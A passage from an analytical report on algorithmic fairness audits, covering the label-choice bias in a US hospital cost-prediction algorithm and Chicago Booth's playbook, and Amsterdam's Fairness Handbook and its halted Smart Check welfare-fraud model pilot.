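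Defining the requirement early and precisely, the stage that research has mostly neglected, led to a large improvement. Some of the improvement follows from the design, however, because the agents remove the same kind of dependence that the test detects. The test also changes only characteristics such as race, age and religion, so a program that rejected applicants by postcode would pass.

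## Chicago Booth's bias playbook and the health-care algorithm behind it

American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Its developer had left race out of the inputs, yet Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. Two of the four researchers later helped turn their method into the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, published for other organisations to follow.

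### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The algorithm chose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

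The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

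The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs over the coming year. Sick people tend to cost more, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs and childcare. They also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of Black patients' lower trust in the health system. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues call this "label choice bias", a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict and the recorded outcome it predicts.

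Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Methods that rely on human review to catch errors, as Estonia's can, may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

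### Changing the label

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, not what a better algorithm could achieve, because the researchers used each patient's race and actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

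They then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. All three used the same training method and excluded race, but each predicted a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers tested the models on the third of the data they had held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

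| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The models differed only in their labels, so the labels explain why they chose different patients. The table also suggests that fairness need not conflict with a hospital's budget. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable cost selected more Black patients than the model trained on total cost, and its patients accounted for more of the avoidable cost.

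Obermeyer and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that retrained algorithms "just work better, for everyone", because the number of places is limited. If a hospital switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions, 126 of every 1,000 places would move from white patients to Black patients. The switch is easy to defend, because the patients who gain places are sicker, but others would lose theirs.

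The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on its own data about 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. After adjusting for risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction results from how the test was designed, since the new label includes health and the measure of bias counts illnesses.

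This was also a test on stored data. NCQA, a health-care quality organisation, summarised a talk by Obermeyer in *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* (2021). The summary reports that the retrained algorithm was "84% less biased" but doesn't mention that the test used stored data, so a reader could easily think the figure describes a product in use.

It is unclear whether the improved version reached patients. In February 2024 Obermeyer told American senators that he had worked unpaid with the algorithm's developer to rebuild it, but did not know which version the company was selling. The transcript, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), identifies the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The committee's chairman suggested that biased algorithms still affected 100 million patients. Obermeyer did not confirm the number, but said he had seen no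 evidence that companies had withdrawn the algorithms that predict cost. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he states that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today".

### The playbook's four steps

An organisation that follows the playbook first lists every algorithm it uses or is developing. Obermeyer and colleagues define an algorithm as any quantitative information used to inform a decision-maker, so the list includes simple points scores for the risk of death as well as machine-learning models. Because staff may not think of their tools as algorithms, the team asks them open questions about how they make decisions, and searches health records for fields with names such as "score" or "risk". A senior executive, the "steward", is responsible for the list and works with a committee that should include members of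 the groups most likely to be affected.

In the second step, the team writes down what each algorithm should predict and what it does predict. This can take some detective work. In the playbook's example, a hospital manager describes a tool as a "risk engine", and the team discovers only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost. The ideal target depends on the decision that the algorithm informs, so the team also has to ask what the manager uses the scores for. The result is a table like this one, which is based on four of the playbook's six examples:

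| Algorithm's use | What it should predict | What it does predict | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care | Health needs | Total cost | Hospitals and insurers spend less on equally sick Black patients |
| Emergency triage | Conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the patient's expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Patients who choose not to come | Patients who don't come for any reason | Some patients find it harder to get to the clinic |
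| Grading arthritis of the knee | Severity of the disease | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

The team then picks a high-risk algorithm and measures it. It chooses which groups to compare, checks whether the training data represents them, and ranks patients by score. At each level of the ranking, it compares the groups' averages, first for the outcome that the algorithm predicts and then for the one that it should predict. For the hospital algorithm, the two comparisons give very different answers:

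| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (what it predicts) | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions (what it should predict) | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

In the second comparison, the algorithm fails the playbook's definition of fairness, under which two people with the same score should have the same needs, whatever their race. A team that made only the first comparison would have concluded that the algorithm was fair. No single measure captures health, so Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the second comparison with laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients were sicker on most of these measures across most levels of risk.

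The third step is to correct the algorithm. The team first tries to retrain it on one of the measures that revealed the bias, then repeats the comparison. If that is impossible, perhaps because a supplier won't allow it, the team can buy or collect other data. One of the playbook's partners wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. Models that do this often treat people who have never had a test as though their blood sugar were low. The partner trained its model only on patients with test results, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predictions. According to early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

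If nothing reduces the bias enough, the organisation suspends the algorithm or stops using it. The playbook doesn't define "enough", so the organisation has to set its own limit, as under Microsoft's checklist.

The last step is to set up a permanent team that keeps the list up to date, checks that developers document their decisions, and audits algorithms on a schedule. The audits are repeated because a model's performance can change when a hospital buys new equipment or treats different patients. Staff also get a way to report concerns without repercussions, which some of the practitioners in Microsoft's study badly wanted.

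### Use by hospitals and insurers

Chicago Booth's centre for applied AI began helping organisations in November 2019, a month after the study appeared. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* reports that the centre hardly had to advertise. It also reports that New York State opened an investigation into one health system's use of the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues report working with dozens of organisations and thank several by name, including the insurers Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina.

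Their most detailed account concerns triage at a large academic medical centre. Nearly every American emergency department ranks patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to need. Doctors and experienced nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and data scientists helped translate the list into diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. The index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. When the playbook came out, the team was still preparing to develop a better algorithm, so the case shows that the check can find a problem in a second setting, but not yet that it led to a remedy.

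Later reports give clearer evidence of interest in the idea than of use of the playbook. NASHP, an organisation that advises American states on health policy, describes the playbook and notes that Pennsylvania has taken steps to understand bias in algorithms. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, another health-care framework, includes a question on label bias, namely whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A developer could answer "yes" without measuring anything, whereas the playbook requires a comparison with data.

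Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which has nearly three million members, regularly conducts "equity audits" of its AI programmes. *How a not-for-profit health plan is working to remove bias from AI* (Coppola, 2024), an article from the insurer's own news service, reports that one of its executives credits the 2019 study with prompting the health-care community to keep examining its algorithms. For its heart-disease programmes, the insurer compares the proportion of Black and Hispanic members that its algorithms select with the proportion of Black and Hispanic Americans who have heart disease. This check is simpler than the playbook's but cruder, because the insurer's members may differ from the national population. An algorithm could also select the right number of Black members but not the sickest ones. The article gives no results.

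None of these accounts compares patients' treatment before and after an organisation adopted the playbook, or organisations that adopted it with others that didn't. The large measured gain came before the playbook existed, and the researchers who devised the check also ran it and wrote the instructions. The manufacturer's replication makes the original finding more credible. The experiments show that the check can work when experts run it, but not how often a hospital's own staff would identify the right target or whether managers would act on the result.

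One obstacle is that the people who buy an algorithm may not know what it predicts. In his testimony, Obermeyer proposed that government health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state this plainly, so that nobody can sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health risks". He also wanted algorithms to be tested on independent data. Dandelion Health, a company he co-founded, offers such tests for free.

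### When there is no better label

The hospital could change its label because the researchers had linked insurance claims to medical records with diagnoses and test results. Many organisations lack comparable data. Courts have records of arrests but not of every crime, and in welfare investigations the label may rest on an investigator's subjective judgement.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) looked for a partial remedy when cost is the only label available. Using an artificial version of the hospital's data, released by the 2019 researchers, they trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available variables and one with 128, which excluded past costs and demographic characteristics. The smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients,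 however many patients were selected in total.

More information made the selection worse because past spending reflects access to care as well as illness. If two people are equally ill today, the one with higher past bills will probably have higher bills next year too, but won't necessarily be sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which the extra variable has a linear effect. Leaving the variable out improves predictions of the true outcome if its relationships with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other variables are held constant.

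This qualifies the playbook's advice to concentrate on the target rather than the inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. Even if that is right, the inputs can still affect how biased it is. A team can't confirm which variables to drop without data on the true outcome, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting those data for a small sample or testing a range of plausible assumptions.

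A sample may also be enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool called AEquity, which its developers tried on the cost example with the same three labels. They report that 1,024 records, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased label. Someone still has to think of the better label and find it in the records.

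Even a better label can hide a difference in health between Black and white patients, because doctors can diagnose a chronic condition only in a patient they see. Suppose they record 90% of white patients' conditions but only 75% of Black patients'. If both groups average 3.6 recorded conditions at a given score, the algorithm passes the check, although the true averages are 4.0 for white patients and 4.8 for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using several measures. Laboratory results are of limited help, because they too exist only for patients who came in.

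### Unfairness that the label check misses

An algorithm with a perfect label can still make more mistakes about one group. In the earlier tax example, a model whose flags were equally reliable for both groups wrongly flagged a larger share of group A's correct returns. Comparing only the flagged returns would not reveal this. The playbook allows other metrics and leaves the choice to the team. For triage, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend looking particularly at missed cases, because an unnecessary assessment does little harm and a missed emergency may be fatal.

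The check on the hospital algorithm also relies on a common assumption among health systems that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. But a patient with six chronic conditions may be too ill for extra appointments to help much, while a patient with two might avoid a hospital stay because of them. Neither cost nor the number of illnesses measures this benefit. To find out who benefits, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra care.

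Finally, a team can find gaps only between the groups it compares. The 2019 study compared Black and white patients, and Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues note that their categories did not let them study people with overlapping racial and ethnic identities. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing, Mark Sendak of the Health AI Partnership said there were almost no studies of bias against disabled people in the algorithms now in use. Disabled patients who struggle to reach a clinic may well have low costs for their level of illness, as Black patients did, but a hospital that compares patients only by race would not detect this.

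## Amsterdam's fairness handbook and its welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, published details of the model, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. When the city tried the model on live applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

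### The Fairness Pipeline

The City of Amsterdam published *The Fairness Handbook*, its guidance on such projects, in May 2022. The city had already checked a model for detecting illegal holiday rentals and described how it turned the theory of bias into a practical method.

The core of the handbook is the Fairness Pipeline, which has five phases:

1. **Turning the problem into a model.** The team first considers how a predictive model would solve the problem, what other solutions exist and why they are not enough, why it needs AI, and how it will know whether the project has succeeded. These questions guard against the "solutionist trap" of overestimating technology. The team then fills in an impact assessment, lists the people and groups affected, and discusses with them which kinds of mistake would be more acceptable.
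2. **Collecting and processing data.** The team records where the data came from. In a "feature review", it goes through the model's input variables, or features, with people who know the field. For each one, they write down what it means, why it should predict the outcome, and which protected characteristic it might stand in for.
3. **Building the model.** The city prefers models that people can interpret. The team measures how much each feature matters and checks with staff that the important ones make sense. It also changes single facts to see what happens. If a life-insurance quote rises sharply when an applicant's travel history changes from Italy to Lebanon, the model may be biased against a nationality.
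4. **Evaluation.** The team chooses a definition of fairness, a metric, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap. It then measures the model and discusses the results with the people involved. If it finds bias, it returns to an earlier phase.
5. **Deployment.** The team trains staff not to trust the model too readily, summarises its limits in a short model card, and names the people who will handle complaints and record errors. When it retrains a fraud model, it includes people whom investigators checked and cleared, so that the model doesn't learn only from those they caught.

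The city borrowed a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric from Aequitas, a toolkit developed at the University of Chicago. A team first decides whether to compare groups by how often the model selects them or by how often it makes mistakes about them. If the team compares mistakes, it next decides whether it trusts its labels, and then whether the model leads to help or to punishment. This matters because a model that distributes help harms people who need it when it misses them, while a punitive model harms people it wrongly flags.

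For a punitive model, the last choice depends on whose risk the team cares about. The team can measure the share of people wrongly flagged among everyone in a group, among those who did nothing wrong (the false positive rate), or among those the model flagged (the false discovery rate).

The weak point is the step where a team decides whether it trusts its labels. The City of Amsterdam assumes that a team can trust the labels in most datasets, but in its advice on the first phase it warns that fraud is hard to observe and measure. A fraud team that takes this warning seriously should answer that it doesn't trust its labels. The tree then leads to counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal diagram showing how characteristics such as age influence a decision. The city concedes that people rarely agree on the diagram.

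A report from Eindhoven University of Technology (TUe, 2026) lists the handbook among several Dutch frameworks. According to the report, lawyers and data scientists often still don't know how far bias measurements overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A team could therefore complete the bias analysis without knowing whether its model is lawful.

### What Smart Check was meant to do

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, as a scandal over childcare benefits was becoming public. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the fullest account of the Smart Check project. It republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and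 the newspaper Trouw.

In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements and summon applicants to city hall, and they sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and applicants may wait longer for money while they are investigated. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

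The model would flag applications for review but would not reject any by itself. According to *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

Smart Check used 15 features, including whether a person had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets, and how many addresses the city had on file for them. Others drew on information about income and housing. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

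The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of the investigation, adds that more than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model was therefore trained on cases that someone had already found suspicious, but it had to score all applicants.

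There is no documentation that the Smart Check team used *The Fairness Handbook*. The Algorithm Register lists a framework from the Dutch Court of Audit, a privacy assessment, an AI impact assessment, a human-rights assessment, a security scan and an ethical guide, but not the handbook. The handbook came out in the same month that the city tested its first model. By then the team had already chosen its data, label and features, which limits what the handbook could have contributed. Smart Check and the handbook have much in common, including an interpretable model, a bias analysis and reweighting, but the team could have taken all of these from the research that the handbook summarises. Smart Check is therefore a test of the kind of process that the handbook recommends, not of the handbook itself.

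### The Participation Council's objection

The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that represents the people Smart Check would have scored.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design began. The members' comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. Two more meetings did not persuade them, and in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

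The 3% figure is not decisive, because Smart Check was meant to detect substantial errors as well as fraud. But the council objected to having the system at all, and shortening the list of features could not resolve that objection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The city went ahead, and its elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

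Benefit recipients outside Amsterdam probably share this distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions and discusses Smart Check as an example. In that research, the prospect of a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected such systems. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in development. Amsterdam did that, but didn't give them the power to stop the project.

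### Choosing the false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

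Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. It flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. Dutch applicants fared better on the first three metrics but worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

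The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city needs to know only whom it wrongly flagged and how large each group is. To calculate the rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated had done nothing wrong.

However, even when false positive shares are equal, innocent people in one group can be much more likely to be flagged than those in another. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that doesn't deserve investigation. The published figures imply that this proportion was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have been almost a third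 more likely to be flagged. And if biased caseworkers had labelled too many non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the metric would have understated the harm.

The problem is smaller when most people in both groups have done nothing wrong, because the two metrics are then nearly the same. This condition presumably holds for ordinary applications, so the metric was more defensible for the live system than for the test data.

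A team that relied on the handbook could have misread these results in another way. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same catch rate. The handbook's formula for it is correct flags divided by all flags, which is one minus the false discovery rate. For Smart Check this gives 67% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch applicants, a modest difference that seems to favour the non-Dutch. The correct calculation shows that the false positive rate is 18 percentage points higher for non-Dutch applicants. The catch rates implied by the figures also differ, at about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants.

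### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on recent applications. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's metric, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

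To correct the model's bias against people with non-Western nationalities, the team used reweighting. An invented example shows how the standard version works. Suppose the training data contains 600 people with a Western nationality, of whom 270 (45%) have a positive label, and 400 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 240 (60%) do. Overall, 51% are positive. If labels had nothing to do with nationality, there would be 306 positive cases in the first group and 204 in the second. The weight is this expected number divided by the actual one:

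| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

During training, an error on a case weighted 1.23 counts for more than an error on one weighted 0.85. After weighting, 51% of each group is positive, so using a feature as a proxy for nationality helps the model less. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four groups in the same directions, though its actual weights would have been different.

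In tests, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. In internal testing, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

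The handbook might not have prevented this oversight, because its list of 20 protected characteristics includes pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood. Experience should have been a better guide, because Amsterdam had used an older scorecard that counted parenthood as a risk factor for fraud.

The city also had some warning that such corrections can fall short. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that a researcher completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data. Reweighting does not correct the subjective labels or the unrepresentative selection of cases in Smart Check's data.

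### Narrowing several gaps at once

Reweighting narrowed the gap in the false positive share but considerably widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The impossibility results show that certain gaps can't all be zero at once, but they don't show that narrowing one gap must widen another. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in presenting the outcome as mathematically guaranteed and arguing that, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another.

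The first model itself left room for improvement on all four metrics. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, and suppose better data lets the model avoid 20 wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants and find 80 more cases among Dutch applicants that do deserve investigation. The gaps, in percentage points, would change as follows:

| Gap between the groups | First model | Invented better model |
|---|---|---|
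| Selection rate | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.5 |

All the gaps narrow, but none disappears. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only when a model is close to the limit of what its data allows, or when a team shifts errors between groups without improving the predictions, which is roughly what Amsterdam did. A team that believes every gain requires an equal loss elsewhere has no reason to look for better labels or more informative features.

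### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening. That would mean the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance.

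The results were poor by either account. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

De Koning's team could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and some members were uncomfortable about continuing when a flag had real consequences. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city's government, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000,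 plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Possible causes

The threshold probably explains the rise in investigations. Suppose that in data where half the cases are positive, 56 of every 100 applications that score 0.56 deserve investigation, a ratio of 56 right flags to 44 wrong ones. If only 7% of live applications are positive, there are 93 negatives for every 7 positives. The ratio becomes 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, so only about 9% of flags at that score are right. For 56% of flags at the threshold to be right, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94. This estimate is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share is unknown. But it shows how a threshold that suits the training data can be much too low for live applications. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

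The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected. The training cases seem to have had more positive labels among non-Dutch applicants, and if live applications had no such difference, correcting for it would have shifted errors towards Dutch applicants. But this can't fully explain the reversal, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted by sex.

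Chance could explain some of the gap between women and men. If the pilot had equal numbers of each, a gap of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged more than about 300 of the 1,600 applicants. Even if it had flagged twice as many people as caseworkers usually did, the total would have been only about 220, including correct flags. De Koning's request for more time was therefore statistically reasonable, although more testing would also have exposed more applicants to needless investigations.

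The labels may also explain the bias in the pilot, where both the model and the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. This may be a coincidence, but city staff also decided which flags were wrong. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily after looking into a case, those groups would have more recorded false positives whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. To test this, the city could have had two employees judge the same applications separately and compared their answers.

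The available figures can't separate these causes. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The arrangement was unusually open, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

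### Whether the process worked

The process arguably succeeded, because it stopped a bad system. The pilot was small, and the city measured both accuracy and bias and acted on the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social-security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. By comparison, Amsterdam's tests clearly made a difference. The decision to stop still depended heavily on one official's judgement. If the city had agreed in advance how large a gap between groups was acceptable, he would have had a firmer basis for stopping the pilot, and de Koning would have had a clearer target for another attempt.

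The process also failed at its main task, making the model fair. The city brought in welfare recipients late, overlooked parents and carried a threshold over from unrepresentative data. The handbook recommends involving affected people throughout and making sure that the training data resembles the target population. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* therefore overstates how complete the process was when it states that Amsterdam followed "every piece of advice" in the responsible-AI playbook and the system still failed. Better execution might have produced a better pilot, but if a well-funded city with expert advice makes these mistakes, most other organisations probably will too.

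The third reading is that the city never properly considered whether it should build the system. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, argued that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government should use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. He also warned that balancing the errors for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off. The published figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover only one characteristic at a time.

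Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, worried that the city's "many protocols" had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as what kind of profiling people consider justified.

The order of events supports this reading. The Participation Council asked the city to stop in March 2022, and the city responded by improving the model. It later stopped because of the pilot's results. If those had been good, the city would presumably have expanded the system, even though the council's objection about fundamental rights would have been just as valid. The handbook's opening questions at least require a team to consider other solutions, but the team that wants to build the model also answers the questions.

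The city's auditors had noticed some of these weaknesses. In October 2023, a few weeks before the pilot ended, the city executive replied to a report from the local audit office on how Amsterdam manages its algorithms in general. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the auditors found that the city's rules adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks, and they recommended a tool for testing whether an algorithm is feasible. The executive accepted the recommendations. It promised to specify who carries out which bias analysis and when, and to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms. Elected politicians would then decide on these systems before they go live, although a city may already have spent years on a system by that stage.

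### Back to the caseworkers

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's own analysis found this process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

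Their point is fair, but it doesn't show that the city should have kept the model. In the pilot, Smart Check had the same kind of bias as the caseworkers, was no more accurate and led to more investigations. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, saw no contradiction in opposing both the model and the existing system. She agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and said the council had always held that view.

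There were also options besides the model and the caseworkers. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. In the handbook's terms, that model would be assistive, so its mistakes would deprive people of an offer of help instead of subjecting them to an investigation.

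The city's measurement of its caseworkers could still be useful, because it found a bias that training or clearer rules might reduce. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do.

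## Whether teams that follow the same steps reach the same result

Amsterdam judged its welfare model by comparing how many people it wrongly flagged in each nationality group. Another city using the same handbook could have compared parents with other applicants and reached a different conclusion about the same model. Almost every framework tells teams to compare results across groups but lets them choose the groups and the metric.

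The invented bank from the Singapore example shows how much can depend on that choice. Its loan model without age passed because the bank compared applicants under 30 with older ones and counted only those who would repay. Another team might split applicants at 25, as researchers often do with the German Credit data. Suppose 150 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are under 25. Of these, 110 would repay and the model approves 77 of them, along with 10 of the 40 who would default. The gaps between younger and older applicants, in percentage points, are then:

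| What the team compares | Split at 30 | Split at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among all applicants | 13.5 | 23.1 |
| Approval rate among applicants who would repay | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 4.3 | 7.1 |

With a limit of ten points, the model passes three of these comparisons and fails the other three. A team could use any of the six and still satisfy a framework that requires only groups, a metric and a limit. Real teams have far more options. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use.

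### How product teams chose metrics and groups

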